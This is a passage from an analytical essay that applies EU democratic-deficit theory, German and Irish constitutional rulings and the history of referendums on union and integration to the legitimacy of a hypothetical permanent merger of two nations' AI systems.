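The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that the Union should not be democratic in the usual sense. He saw it mainly as a regulator that corrects market failures in ways that can leave everyone better off. *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Follesdal and Hix, 2006) summarises his view that a parliamentary majority in charge of this work would use it to take from some groups and give to others. Majone thought the Union needed credibility more than democracy, and that it could earn credibility through open procedures, expert staff, judicial review and protection for minorities. He later wrote, in *The Democratic Deficit and All That* (2012), that everyone familiar with the treaties would admit that the Union's decisions do not satisfy even basic democratic principles. This fits his earlier position, since he had never relied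 on those principles to justify the Union.

Follesdal and Hix accept the argument that experts can reasonably decide alone on policies that benefit everyone and have one best solution, but think few policies are like that. In the range they describe, courts applying settled property law and agencies setting food safety standards come closest. Interest rates and competition policy come next, then the rules of the single market, which hurt some producers, and finally spending, where every gain for farmers costs taxpayers something.

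The goals of a merged system would belong at the spending end. In the two-country example, the governments' merger was efficient by their own standards, but so was every other division that weighted their wishes differently. Experts could rule out wasteful divisions, but their expertise would give them no basis for choosing among the efficient ones. Majone's defence would apply much better to a narrower merger, such as a common system that only checked whether either country was building a banned weapon.

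The European Central Bank is perhaps the closest existing equivalent of a merged system with a fixed goal. The EU treaties make price stability its main objective and forbid governments to try to influence the bank, and changing that objective would require the agreement of every member state. But the treaties do not define price stability, so the bank has done so. In 1998 it chose inflation below 2 per cent, in 2003 it changed this to "below, but close to" 2 per cent, and in 2021 it adopted a target of 2 per cent. These changes were modest, and anyone could compare inflation with the target, but a goal such as two nations' flourishing would leave far more room for interpretation.

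Moravcsik agrees with Majone that insulating decisions from electoral pressure is often justified, but he puts more weight on comparing the Union with real governments. Democracies routinely keep central banking, constitutional judgments, prosecutions and trade diplomacy away from direct electoral competition. The Union specialises in such tasks, so it looks less democratic than a national government that also runs schools and hospitals. It was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to West European voters (health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxation). He concludes that critics should object either to modern delegation in general or to some feature peculiar to the Union.

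He gives three reasons for insulating such work. Most people don't want to spend the time needed to master it. Judges can protect individuals and minorities better if they don't depend on majorities. Insulated officials may also represent the majority better than an elected body that a well-organised interest has captured, as when protected industries defeat the interests of millions of consumers.

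Follesdal and Hix collected five common criticisms of the Union and reconstructed Moravcsik's answers. They had to infer his answer about elections because he did not address that criticism directly.

| Criticism | Moravcsik's answer |
|---|---|
| Ministers have gained power at the expense of national parliaments | Ministers answer to elected governments, and parliaments and media increasingly watch them |
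| The European Parliament is too weak | It has gained more power than any other institution, and can reject laws and a proposed Commission |
| European elections are really about national politics | Voters care little about the issues the Union handles |
| The Union is too distant and hard to understand | Its documents are easier to obtain than those of most national governments |
| Its policies drift away from what voters want | So many people must agree that only centrist policies pass |

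The first answer seems to conflict with Moravcsik's own 1994 argument that negotiating abroad frees executives from control at home. He sees some truth in describing the Union as a cartel of national and European officials, but argues that this does not make it illegitimate, because those officials work within tight limits and under elected governments.

In *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics*, Moravcsik would give international bodies the benefit of the doubt when they match the general practice of national democracies. That standard would count against a broad, permanent merger of AI systems, because no democracy has a central bank or court that also commands its armed forces under goals nobody can amend. His argument from voters' indifference would fail too, because most people would probably care who controls the armed forces, even if technical standards for lawnmowers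 may bore them.

### The missing contest over leaders and policies

Follesdal and Hix concede to Moravcsik that the Union's policies may be close to what the average European wants. They argue that this is not enough, for two reasons.

An institution whose policies match what people want now may not keep matching it. A benevolent ruler can give people what they want for years, but people who cannot remove that ruler have no assurance that the ruler or a successor will continue to do so. Elections provide some assurance because voters can remove leaders who stop serving them. An institution therefore has to show that it will reliably respond to people in future, whatever its present record.

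The other reason is that people form many of their views during political arguments. Parties propose rival policies, journalists question them, and voters discover which they prefer. Without this contest, a poll can record what people currently think of the Union's policies but not what they would have thought after hearing the alternatives. Low interest also proves little, because an issue on which all the main parties agree rarely makes the news. Moravcsik had treated voters' indifference as a reason not to hold a contest, but Follesdal and Hix argue that the lack of a contest partly causes that indifference.

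Opposition parties allow people to reject a government without rejecting the political system. Follesdal and Hix argue that the Union has no such opposition, so people who dislike its policies tend to turn against the Union itself. In a reply to Moravcsik that the Institut Delors put online in 2018, Pepper Culpepper adds that the mainstream parties of left and right built the Union together and support it. He says the strongest opposition therefore comes from the margins, even though elites and the public differ enormously over the benefits of membership.

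Later changes answer part of this criticism. Since 2009, the Parliament has had an equal say with the Council on most laws. In 2014, the main European party groups named candidates for president of the Commission before the European Parliament election, and national leaders then nominated the largest group's candidate, Jean-Claude Juncker. In 2019, the leaders passed over all the lead candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen, which showed that they can still ignore the contest when they dislike its result. She was her group's candidate in 2024 and won a second term. Turnout in European Parliament elections fell to about 43 per cent in 2014 but rose to about 51 per cent in 2019 and stayed there in 2024.

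The argument about how people form their views is a reason not to rely on surveys when merging AI systems. Negotiators could poll both populations carefully, build a system that matched the answers, and still give people something they would have rejected after debating rival drafts. After a permanent merger, opposition parties could still criticise the system's goals but could never offer to change them, so citizens who disliked those goals could only oppose the whole system.

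### Whether governments follow public opinion

Governments could once decide on European integration fairly freely because few voters paid attention, a situation political scientists called the "permissive consensus". Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, argue that a "constraining dissensus" has replaced it. Integration has become an issue in elections and referendums, people's sense of identity strongly shapes their views of it, and public preferences have become decisive in how much authority the Union gets.

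Hodson and Puetter (2019) object that integration intensified after the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s, which created the European Union and planned its single currency. They argue that mainstream governing parties found ways around public opposition. Both accounts could be partly true if opposition made governments avoid referendums and overt treaty changes while they extended cooperation by other means. In that case, stronger public feeling about AI might make governments more secretive about merging AI systems instead of more responsive.

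Hagemann and colleagues tested directly whether governments respond to public opinion, using their votes in the Council between January 1999 and October 2011. They compared each vote with how favourably the country's citizens had viewed EU membership six months earlier, and allowed for unemployment, inflation, payments from the Union's budget and the governing parties' own positions. They left out votes on agriculture, financial affairs and the internal market because laws in these areas rarely extend the Union's authority, so voters would learn little about a government's attitude to integration from a vote against one.

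Governments voted no or abstained more often when their citizens had become less favourable to the Union, but the difference was small in absolute terms. They opposed only 1.33 per cent of the proposals in the sample, or about 13 in every 1,000. When parties at home were paying more attention to Europe, a typical fall in public support added between one and three opposed proposals per 1,000, an increase of roughly 8 to 23 per cent.

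The votes didn't change what became law, since every proposal that reached a vote eventually passed. Hagemann and colleagues therefore call this "signal responsiveness", meaning that a government votes no to show people at home that it shares their doubts. The signal does reach the public to some extent. Newspapers in seven countries ran 0.4 articles on an average law if none of those countries' governments opposed it and 1.4 if three did. In September 2011, for instance, Spain voted against higher motorway charges for lorries, and the Spanish press reported both the charges and the vote.

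Final votes may also understate governments' influence, because ministers settle most disagreements before voting. Studying how governments bargain helps correct for this. Schneider (2016), in *Responsive Governance in the European Union*, combined a survey experiment in Germany with data on 28 members' negotiating positions and success. She argues that governments defend positions their voters favour and bargain harder for them, especially before national elections. Her book *The Responsive Union* extends this into a general account of how national elections shape European cooperation. Other governments sometimes quietly help one that has to look tough at home, which gives its voters a misleading picture of how hard it fought.

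Researchers disagree about what makes governments respond to public opinion. Wratil, in *Democratic Responsiveness in the European Union*, finds that responsiveness depends on the electoral system, how near an election is and how much attention an issue gets. Franchino, Kayser and Wratil (2022), in *Electoral competitiveness and responsiveness*, find that governing parties respond to the risk of losing their position in the party system, but not to the prospect of an early election. The most recent of these studies, Scotto di Vettimo's *Multi-Level Politics in Action*, compares European policies from 1994 to 2024 with what people wanted in each policy area, and argues that national elections make the policies more responsive to public opinion.

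In all these explanations except the electoral system, governments respond because they fear losing something later. A government negotiating a merger would face the same pressure before it signed, especially close to an election. It could also act on that pressure more effectively than a minister in the Council, because either government in a two-country merger could refuse to sign, whereas a minister can usually be outvoted. The European evidence therefore gives some reason to expect negotiators to take account of public opinion if people know about the talks, but no reason to expect an AI system with fixed goals to do so after the merger.

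### German and Irish courts on what a government may give away

In several countries, citizens have asked courts to stop a European treaty before it took effect. The best-known rulings came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In its Maastricht judgment of October 1993, the court reasoned that the right to vote for the Bundestag would be worthless if the Bundestag gave away so many powers that it had little left to decide. Any voter could therefore complain to the court that a treaty went too far.

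The court let Germany ratify the treaty on certain conditions. The Bundestag had to keep substantial tasks. The treaty had to be specific enough for members to know which powers they were transferring, and the Union could not extend its own powers. If European institutions went beyond what Germany had agreed to, their acts would not bind Germany. The judges also relied on Germany's ability to leave, even though it had joined for an unlimited time.

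A merged system instructed to pursue "the flourishing of both nations" would almost certainly fail the test of being specific, because nobody could tell from those words which decisions the Bundestag had handed over. Published rules and a list of the system's powers would do better, provided the system could not add to the list.

In June 2009, the same court ruled on the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the Union's institutions and for the first time set out a procedure for leaving. The court allowed the treaty but blocked ratification until Germany passed a new law giving its parliament more say over later extensions of the Union's powers. It also went further than in 1993 in limiting what any parliament could approve. It held that joining a European federal state would irrevocably transfer Germany's sovereignty to a new people, and that the German people would have to decide this directly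 because the existing constitution gave no politician the authority to do so.

The judges named areas where a democracy especially needs to be able to govern itself: criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, taxing and spending, social policy, and matters such as education and religion. They held that German soldiers could not be sent abroad under European arrangements without the Bundestag's consent. They also noted that Germany had one member of the European Parliament for about every 857,000 people and Malta had one for about every 67,000, and that the Parliament therefore could not represent Europeans as equal citizens in the way the Bundestag represents Germans.

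By this reasoning, a permanent merger that covered armed forces or public spending would need a direct decision by the German people. A government might reply that it was only buying a new kind of equipment jointly with an ally, and that no foreign state had gained authority over Germany. That reply would be weak if Germany could neither switch the equipment off nor change its purpose, because the judges cared whether voters could still decide, regardless of who had taken the decision away from them.

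Ireland's Supreme Court set a lower threshold in *Crotty v An Taoiseach* (1987). Raymond Crotty challenged the Single European Act, a treaty that prepared the single market and committed governments to consult each other on foreign policy and try to reach common positions. On Christmas Eve 1986, a judge ordered the government not to complete ratification. The Supreme Court accepted the market provisions because they did not change the essential scope or aims of what Irish voters had already approved, but it rejected the foreign policy provisions by three votes to two. The majority held that the people had given the government freedom to conduct foreign policy, and the government could not bind itself to use that freedom only in agreement with other states. Ireland had to amend its constitution by referendum before it could ratify the treaty.

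If the Irish court would not accept a duty to consult other governments, it would surely not accept a duty to let a merged system pursue a joint foreign policy. But the court has not treated every commitment as a surrender of power. In 2012 it ruled that Ireland could join a rescue fund for eurozone countries without holding a referendum, because it found that the government was carrying out a policy it had chosen and had not handed over the power to choose.

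The *Crotty* case also shows the drawback of such protection. The Single European Act was due to take effect in January 1987, but one man's lawsuit in a country of about 3.5 million people delayed it until July for more than 300 million people.

Few of the people affected by an AI merger could rely on courts like those in Germany and Ireland. Chinese courts cannot strike down a decision of the national legislature as unconstitutional. American courts can, but they often avoid disputes about foreign affairs, and the US Constitution does not provide for a national referendum. Even the German and Irish courts depended on someone knowing about the treaty and suing before it took effect.

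### Powers that member states can take back

Moravcsik called the idea of a European superstate a myth because the Union did so little of what states do. In 2002 it could raise no more than about 1.3 per cent of its members' combined income. Its staff was about one-fortieth the size of the American federal government's civilian workforce, and it had no police force or army. Members could also act outside it in many areas or opt out of particular rules. In 2020 they loosened one of these limits by agreeing to let the Union borrow up to 750 billion euros to recover from the pandemic, but all of them had to approve the change, and it had an end date.

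These limits restrain the Union even when its democratic procedures fail. If it adopted a law that a member found intolerable, the member's officials could delay applying it and its courts could object. Its government could also leave, as Britain did, and the Union has no soldiers to stop it. In May 2020, the German court found that the European Central Bank had not properly justified a large programme of buying government bonds, and threatened to end the German central bank's part in it. The European Central Bank then provided more documents, which the Bundestag accepted. National institutions could demand an explanation because they still existed and could refuse to cooperate.

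A merger in which both countries handed over their AI systems and assets would remove this leverage. Arguments based on the Union's limited powers would therefore not apply to such a merger, even if they succeed in defending the Union.

European decisions can also be hard to reverse in practice. In 1988, Scharpf described a "joint-decision trap". Once governments have agreed on a policy, changing it requires the consent of those who benefit from it, so an outdated policy can survive even though most members would not adopt it today. His main example was Europe's expensive system of farm subsidies. The same trap would exist in a merger of AI systems, even one that both governments could amend. If one government gained from a mistake in the merged system's goals, it could keep the mistake by refusing to agree to a correction.

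A supporter of permanence could also point out that Germany's constitution makes some principles permanent. Since 1949 it has forbidden any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the principles of democracy and the rule of law, and few Germans complain. Two governments might say that they were doing the same for peace. But the German clause leaves taxes, alliances, welfare and most other questions to each new parliament, and it protects voters' power to change their minds about them. A permanent ban on attacking the other country would resemble the German clause, but a permanent division of resources between security, welfare and reserves would settle questions that the clause keeps open.

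## The record of referendums on union and integration

German and Irish judges have ruled that some transfers of power need the people's direct approval. Voters have been deciding on unions of states since the nineteenth century and on European integration since 1972, so there is a long record of how such votes turn out.

Four tests help show whether a vote amounted to consent. The question should be clear enough for voters to know what a yes would mean. The consequences of a no should be tolerable enough that they can refuse. They should have adequate information, some of it from people independent of the proposal's backers. The result should bind the government, whichever way it goes.

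### Scotland, Australia, Newfoundland and Germany

Scotland and England united in 1707 without a popular vote. The Scottish Parliament went through the treaty article by article over the winter and approved it in January by more than 40 votes. Few Scots had any part in electing that parliament. Towns, counties and parishes sent it dozens of petitions, nearly all against the union, and crowds rioted in Edinburgh and Glasgow. In the Alien Act of 1705, England had also threatened to treat Scots as foreigners and ban their main exports to England unless Scotland accepted England's choice of the next monarch or agreed to discuss a union. England withdrew the threat before the talks began, but Scots knew that England could renew it.

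In 2014, Scots voted on whether to be an independent country. Turnout was 84.6 per cent, and 55.3 per cent of voters said no. This later consent partly makes up for the lack of consent to the union in 1707, because the British government had promised to respect a vote to leave. A permanent AI merger would make such later consent impossible, because citizens could not choose to stay if they had no option to leave.

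The Australian colonies asked far more of their people. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Federation Fact Sheet 1*, they sent delegates to a representative convention in 1897 and held referendums on a federal constitution between 1898 and 1900. Voters wrote yes or no in a box. The percentages here come from the counts in the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Resource Sheet 5*:

| Colony | Yes in 1898 | Yes in 1899 or 1900 |
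|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| Victoria | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| South Australia | 67.4% | 79.5% |
| Tasmania | 81.3% | 94.4% |
| Queensland | no vote | 55.4% |
| Western Australia | no vote | 69.5% |

In the 1898 referendums on Australian federation, turnout ranged from 25 per cent in Tasmania to 50 per cent in Victoria. New South Wales had set a minimum of 80,000 yes votes and got only 71,595, so the proposal failed there. The colonies' premiers then revised the draft constitution, and their changes included a promise to put the capital in New South Wales. As AdelaideAZ's *south australians vote by huge margin* notes, New South Wales needed only a simple majority the next time. The 107,420 yes votes there would also have met the old minimum.

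In the Australian federation referendums, the question was clear, the colonies could have carried on separately, and the result counted, but many people could not vote. The Australian Electoral Commission's *the referendums* points out that the yes voters were not a majority of the population. About 423,000 people voted yes in the final round, in colonies with some 3.8 million inhabitants. Women could vote only in South Australia and Western Australia. Queensland and Western Australia generally barred Indigenous Australians, Asians, Africans and Pacific Islanders. The new federal parliament gave most women the vote in 1902, but Indigenous Australians did not all have it until 1962. People excluded from the founding vote had to wait for those who had taken part to let them in. If a merged AI system's goals were fixed, people given a vote later could not change them.

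Western Australia voted to join the Australian federation only after the British Parliament had enacted the federal constitution, and while people in its eastern goldfields were trying to form a separate colony. In 1933, two thirds of its voters chose to leave, a majority similar in size to the one that had approved joining. The British Parliament refused to consider the state's petition, and Western Australia is still part of Australia.

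Newfoundland's 1948 referendums show how much depends on which options are on the ballot. The island had governed itself until it nearly went bankrupt, and a commission appointed by Britain had run it since 1934. An elected National Convention recommended that voters choose between keeping the commission and returning to self-government (then called "responsible government"). Britain added a third option, confederation with Canada. Opponents of confederation had not expected Britain to disregard the convention's recommendation, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums*.

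In Newfoundland's referendum of June 1948, self-government won 44.6 per cent of the vote, confederation with Canada 41.1 per cent and continued rule by the commission 14.3 per cent, on a turnout of about 88 per cent. Britain dropped the commission from the ballot and held a second vote in July. Confederation won it by 52.3 per cent to 47.7, on a turnout of about 85 per cent, and Newfoundland joined Canada in March 1949. Confederation had gained about 14,300 votes between the two ballots and self-government about 1,900, so most of the commission's supporters who voted again probably chose confederation.

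Newfoundland would have governed itself if the option with the most votes in June had won outright. If Britain had followed the convention's advice and left joining Canada off the ballot, the 64,066 people who voted for it could not have done so. Britain had its own reasons for wanting the island to join Canada, but adding the option gave voters more control than the convention's ballot would have, much as offering several drafts does in models of agenda-setting. Voters also had concrete benefits to weigh. Active History's *Newfoundland’s 1948 Referendum* (2018) describes how the promise of a welfare state appealed especially to mothers, while the campaign for self-government relied on patriotism. Voters had seen the terms Canada offered in 1947, but negotiators settled the final ones only after the vote.

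Germany united in 1990 without a referendum. West Germany's constitution allowed Germans to adopt a new constitution together under Article 146, or other parts of Germany to join the existing one under Article 23. The governments chose the second route, which was quicker. East Germans did vote in March 1990 in an election that was largely about unification. Turnout was 93 per cent, and an alliance that wanted rapid accession won 48 per cent of the vote. The new parliament chose accession in August by 294 votes to 62, and unification followed on 3 October. West Germans, about four fifths of the combined population, did not vote in a national election until December, two months after unification.

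There were good reasons to unify Germany quickly. East Germany's economy was collapsing, its people were leaving, and unification needed the consent of Mikhail Gorbachev, who might not stay in power. Hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991. But the haste did not close off later choices. Article 146 of the constitution still allows the German people to replace it with one they freely adopt, although they have never done so. Governments rushing into an AI merger could justify their haste in the same way only if their citizens kept a similar right to replace the arrangement later.

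### Votes on European integration

Voters in the European cases had more formal education and far more media coverage than most of those earlier electorates, but the proposals they voted on were often harder to understand.

| Vote | What voters decided | Result | Turnout | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, June 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | 50.7% no | 83.1% | Denmark negotiated four opt-outs |
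| Denmark, May 1993 | Maastricht Treaty with the opt-outs | 56.7% yes | 86.5% | Denmark ratified |
| Ireland, June 2001 | Nice Treaty | 53.9% no | 34.8% | Declarations on Irish neutrality |
| Ireland, October 2002 | Nice Treaty, with a ban on joining a common defence | 62.9% yes | 49.5% | Ireland ratified |
| France, May 2005 | EU constitution | 54.7% no | 69.4% | Parliament approved the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 |
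| Netherlands, June 2005 | EU constitution | 61.5% no | 63.3% | Parliament approved the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 |
| Ireland, June 2008 | Lisbon Treaty | 53.4% no | 53.1% | Guarantees on tax, abortion, neutrality and the Commission |
| Ireland, October 2009 | Lisbon Treaty with the guarantees | 67.1% yes | 59.0% | Ireland ratified |
| Greece, July 2015 | Lenders' terms for financial help | 61.3% no | 62.5% | The government accepted a new bailout |
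| United Kingdom, June 2016 | Remain in the EU or leave | 51.9% leave | 72.2% | Britain left in January 2020 |

Greece's vote failed all four tests. The ballot asked whether to accept a plan that three institutions had submitted on 25 June, and named two technical documents that hardly anyone had read. The lenders' offer had lapsed before voting day. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras had called the vote only eight days earlier. The banks were shut, and people could withdraw at most 60 euros a day. Eight days after the vote, Tsipras agreed to terms that were in several respects harsher than those the voters had rejected.

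Nobody could reliably tell Greeks what a no vote in the 2015 bailout referendum would lead to. *Noncooperation by Popular Vote* (Walter et al., 2018) found that people's expectations strongly predicted how they voted. Those who thought a no would bring a better offer tended to vote no, and those who thought it would push Greece out of the euro tended to vote yes. Two Greeks who both wanted to keep the euro and soften the cuts could therefore vote in opposite ways. In a referendum on merging AI systems, people who disagreed only about whether the other country was bluffing would split in the same way.

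The British question was short and easy to read, but only the option to remain described an existing arrangement. Leaving could have meant staying in the single market, a looser trade agreement or no agreement, and people who voted to leave had not chosen among these. The House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019. The government was not legally obliged to act on the result, but it had promised to and eventually did. A ballot that offered "merge" or "don't merge" before anyone had written the merged system's goals would also leave one option undefined.

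After French and Dutch voters rejected the European constitution, governments negotiated the Lisbon Treaty, which dropped the word "constitution" and symbols such as the flag and anthem but kept most of the planned changes to the Union's institutions. Critics say that the French and Dutch parliaments approved what their peoples had refused. The defence is stronger in France than critics usually admit, because Nicolas Sarkozy said during his 2007 presidential campaign that he would negotiate a smaller treaty and have parliament ratify it, and voters elected him with 53 per cent. But they were also voting on taxes, crime and immigration, and could not support the rest of his programme while asking for another referendum. If a government can revise a rejected treaty and have parliament ratify it without another referendum, the voters' rejection binds the government only until it has a new text.

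Iceland consulted voters before negotiating. On 29 August 2026, it asked them whether to resume talks on joining the European Union, and 52.8 per cent said no. The government had brought the vote forward after Donald Trump repeatedly said "Iceland" by mistake when talking about taking control of Greenland, according to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026). Supporters argued that EU members would protect each other and that the euro would bring stability. Opponents pointed to fishing rights and the benefits Iceland already has as part of the single market. Turnout was 82.5 per cent, and the prime minister ruled out talks for the rest of the government's term, according to Xinhua's *Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026).

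Icelanders were asked a clear question, their existing arrangement was comfortable, and the government respected their answer. They could not know what terms the talks would have produced, but a yes would only have started the talks. An early vote like this would suit an AI merger well if a vote on the finished text followed, since negotiators could otherwise agree to any terms without the public's approval.

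### Repeat votes as pressure and as renegotiation

Denmark voted twice on Maastricht, and Ireland voted twice on both Nice and Lisbon. Critics say this shows that governments ask again until people agree. No government held a second vote on any of these treaties after a yes, although a narrow yes can reflect a passing mood as easily as a narrow no. The texts of the Nice and Lisbon treaties did not change between the Irish votes. Some of the guarantees given to Ireland between the votes only confirmed what the treaties already meant, for example that Lisbon did not affect Ireland's abortion law.

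The opposite view is that a no vote worked as it should, by sending negotiators back for better terms. Denmark's experience supports this view well. It gained opt-outs from the single currency, common defence, parts of justice policy and Union citizenship. Danes have kept control over these opt-outs, voting to stay out of the euro in 2000, to keep the justice opt-out in 2015, and to give up the defence opt-out in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ireland also won one important change. The Lisbon Treaty would have allowed the Union to reduce the number of commissioners, but every country still has one, largely because Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008.

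In Ireland's two votes on the Nice treaty, the number of people voting no hardly changed, from about 529,000 to 535,000, while yes votes doubled from 453,000 to 906,000. The campaign for the treaty seems mainly to have brought out people who had stayed at home the first time. The totals therefore give little support to the claim that the government wore down its opponents, though they also mean that few opponents found the new assurances convincing. Between the two Lisbon votes, however, no votes fell from 862,000 to 595,000, so many people who had voted no must have changed their minds or stayed at home.

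Better information is only one possible reason the result changed. In a Eurobarometer survey after the 2008 vote, 22 per cent of Irish no voters gave lack of knowledge about the treaty as a reason, which the government could address. But the financial crisis also hit Ireland between the two votes. Unemployment roughly doubled, and falling out with the rest of Europe looked much more dangerous. Both interpretations of the repeat vote are probably right about some of these voters.

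Repeated votes would be more worrying in an AI merger, because a yes could never be put to another vote. Repetition gives both sides another chance when either result can be reversed, but here it would favour the side that wants the merger. Suppose that a merger had a 30 per cent chance of passing on any given day, depending on the news, and that each vote was independent of the last. A single vote would probably fail, but the chance that at least one of three would pass is about 66 per cent. Real votes are not independent, since most people don't change their minds, so the true figure would be lower.

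One remedy is to require voters to approve the merger more than once. Two approvals a year apart would reduce the chance in this example to 9 per cent and give people time to learn about the system. A year might be too long in an arms race, but the governments could freeze development in the meantime if both were willing to let inspectors verify the freeze. Another remedy is to allow a repeat vote only after an independent body certifies that the terms have changed in substance. This rule would clearly allow a repeat vote after changes like Denmark's opt-outs, but not after a declaration that restates the original text.

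### Whether voters judge the treaty or the government

Some political scientists think voters in these referendums mostly judge the government of the day. Mark Franklin and colleagues made this argument in the 1990s about the votes on Maastricht. In France, the treaty passed with only 51 per cent of the vote in September 1992, when President François Mitterrand was unpopular. In Denmark, a Social Democrat had replaced the conservative prime minister by the time of the 1993 vote, and many Social Democratic voters who had rejected the treaty a year earlier now supported it. If they switched because their party now led the government, the yes vote was weak evidence that Danes wanted the treaty.

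Danish researchers, including Karen Siune and Palle Svensson, replied that Danes had voted mainly on their views of European integration, a subject they had been arguing about since 1972. The events of 1993 cannot settle the matter because too much changed at once. Denmark had a new government and the opt-outs, and the Socialist People's Party now backed the treaty it had opposed.

Sara Hobolt's work, especially her book *Europe in Question* (2009), suggests that both sides describe real voters, who differ in how much they know. Someone who knows little about a treaty may vote according to whether they trust the prime minister. Someone who knows more relies more on their view of integration, and an intense campaign increases the number of people who vote that way. Party endorsements can also help people vote according to their own views, provided they know roughly where the parties stand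 on Europe. On this account, voters' competence depends partly on the campaign, which governments and broadcasters can improve.

The two votes on Nice are a useful check because the treaty, the country and the prime minister were the same. John Garry, Michael Marsh and Richard Sinnott compared the two explanations in *"Second-order" versus "Issue-voting" Effects in EU Referendums* (2005). Attitudes to Europe explained votes better than satisfaction with the government both times, and they mattered more in the second, more prominent vote. Views on admitting new members, the treaty's main purpose, predicted the vote much better in 2002 than in 2001. This is some of the best evidence that a repeat vote can express considered opinion.

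The European Commission's polls after the 2005 votes also support this. Among no voters, 18 per cent in France and 14 per cent in the Netherlands gave opposition to their government or its parties as a reason. People may not recognise or admit such motives, so these figures are probably too low. In the Netherlands, the most common reason was a lack of information, which 32 per cent mentioned.

All of this research concerns treaties that built on institutions people had lived with for years. A merged AI system would have no such record, so voters would be more tempted to use the referendum to judge the prime minister instead. A long campaign with public trials of a limited system might reduce that temptation, while a vote called by an unpopular government at ten days' notice would almost certainly increase it.

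### Double majorities and supermajorities

A simple majority across all the members of a union lets a large member outvote the small ones. A double majority prevents this by requiring a majority of all voters and also a majority of the member units, such as states or cantons. Amending Australia's constitution requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. Of 45 proposed amendments, eight have passed, and another five won a national majority but failed in too many states. An amendment that would reduce a state's share of seats in parliament also needs a majority in that state.

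Swiss legislators are arguing over whether to apply such a rule to a package of agreements with the European Union. The agreements would stabilise Switzerland's access to the single market and create a procedure for updating its deals as European law changes. The government favoured an optional referendum, in which a simple majority of voters would decide. The upper house wants a mandatory one, which would also require a majority of the cantons (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026). It voted for this in September by 23 to 17, with three abstentions (*EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*, 2026, in German).

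In the Swiss lower house, one committee voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum on the package of EU deals, and two days later another announced a 15 to 10 vote for an optional one. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reported that the full house was due to debate the package in a session ending on 18 December. The people will vote only after parliament finishes. A separate proposal, the Compass Initiative, would require referendums on international treaties more generally. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament can decide on the Compass Initiative* (2026) reported in August that it was going to parliament.

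The choice of voting rule could decide the outcome. In 1992, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters and 16 of the 23 cantonal votes were against joining the European Economic Area. If another 0.4 per cent of voters had been in favour, the proposal would have won a simple majority but still lost among the cantons. Legislators know this, and they are choosing the rule after seeing the deal, when they can guess which side each rule would help. Governments planning to merge AI systems could avoid this problem by setting the threshold before talks begin.

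Swiss voters will also face a serious information problem. The package runs to 2,228 pages, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package*. Few people will read it, but voters will have months of parliamentary debate and conflicting advice from parties, unions and employers. The upper house spent about 24 hours on the package. A merged AI system might come with a short statement of goals, but people would know less about what it would do than the Swiss will know about the package.

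Double majorities give people in small units a great deal of power. Zurich has about 1.6 million inhabitants and one cantonal vote, while Appenzell Innerrhoden has fewer than 17,000 and half a vote, so a person there counts for nearly 50 times as much in the cantonal tally. The rule does not protect minorities that don't control a canton. In January 1866, Swiss voters narrowly backed a proposal on weights and measures, but it failed because only 9.5 of 22 cantonal votes were in favour. On the same day they approved equal rights of settlement for Jews and naturalised citizens, by 53.2 per cent and 12.5 cantonal votes. If two more cantons had voted no, that measure would also have failed despite its popular majority.

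For a merger, the natural units for counting votes are the two countries. Imagine that A has 50 million voters, B has 200 million, and everyone votes. Under a single count, B's voters could approve the merger even if everyone in A opposed it. If each country must approve, 25 million people in A can block it, a tenth of the combined electorate. That seems justified, since each country would give up something it could never recover. But requiring each country's approval would not protect a region within either one. In 2016, Scotland and Northern Ireland voted to remain in the European Union, and a rule requiring a majority for leaving in each of the United Kingdom's four nations would have kept the country in.

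Supermajority requirements protect minorities wherever they live by raising the share of votes a proposal needs. In 2006, the European Union asked Montenegro to require 55 per cent for independence from its union with Serbia. Turnout was about 86 per cent, 55.5 per cent voted yes, and Serbia accepted the result. Many diplomats had feared that a yes vote between 50 and 55 per cent would be dangerous, because most voters would have chosen independence and been denied it.

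High thresholds always favour whatever happens if the vote fails. That is reasonable when the alternative is ordinary life under existing law, as it was for the Swiss in 1992, but much less so when it is an arms race. The merger's permanence is a reason for a high threshold, but a high threshold also makes a dangerous refusal more likely. Governments could partly resolve this conflict by requiring a simple majority in each country for a merger that expires after a few years, and a much larger majority to make it permanent.

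### A merger vote in two countries, one without free elections

Suppose A has free elections, B does not, and the merger needs a majority in both. The governments put the same question on both ballots and publish the same statement of the merged system's goals. In A, the vote might resemble a good European referendum. Opponents could campaign, experts could disagree in public, and courts could force the government to respect a no. The arms race would still be a bad alternative, and few voters would understand the system, but a yes would show that most voters preferred the merger to the arms race.

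B's government could manipulate a referendum through its wording or timing. In April 1938, a month after German troops had entered Austria, the Nazis asked Austrians to approve both the union with Germany and Hitler's list of candidates in a single question. Officially, 99.7 per cent said yes. Jews could not vote, many opponents were in prison, and the union had already taken effect. B's government could likewise attach a declaration of loyalty to the question, or hold the vote after replacing its chips.

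A voter in B would also have to consider what a no vote could mean for them personally, as well as for the country. If officials could find out how people had voted, or if people believed they could, voters might fear losing their jobs or freedom if they voted no, and the danger of an arms race would hardly affect their choice. Censorship would prevent voters from hearing that the system's goals served the ruling party, and B's government could announce any result it liked. A reported majority of 95 per cent in B would therefore be weaker evidence of public opinion than a majority of 52 per cent in A.

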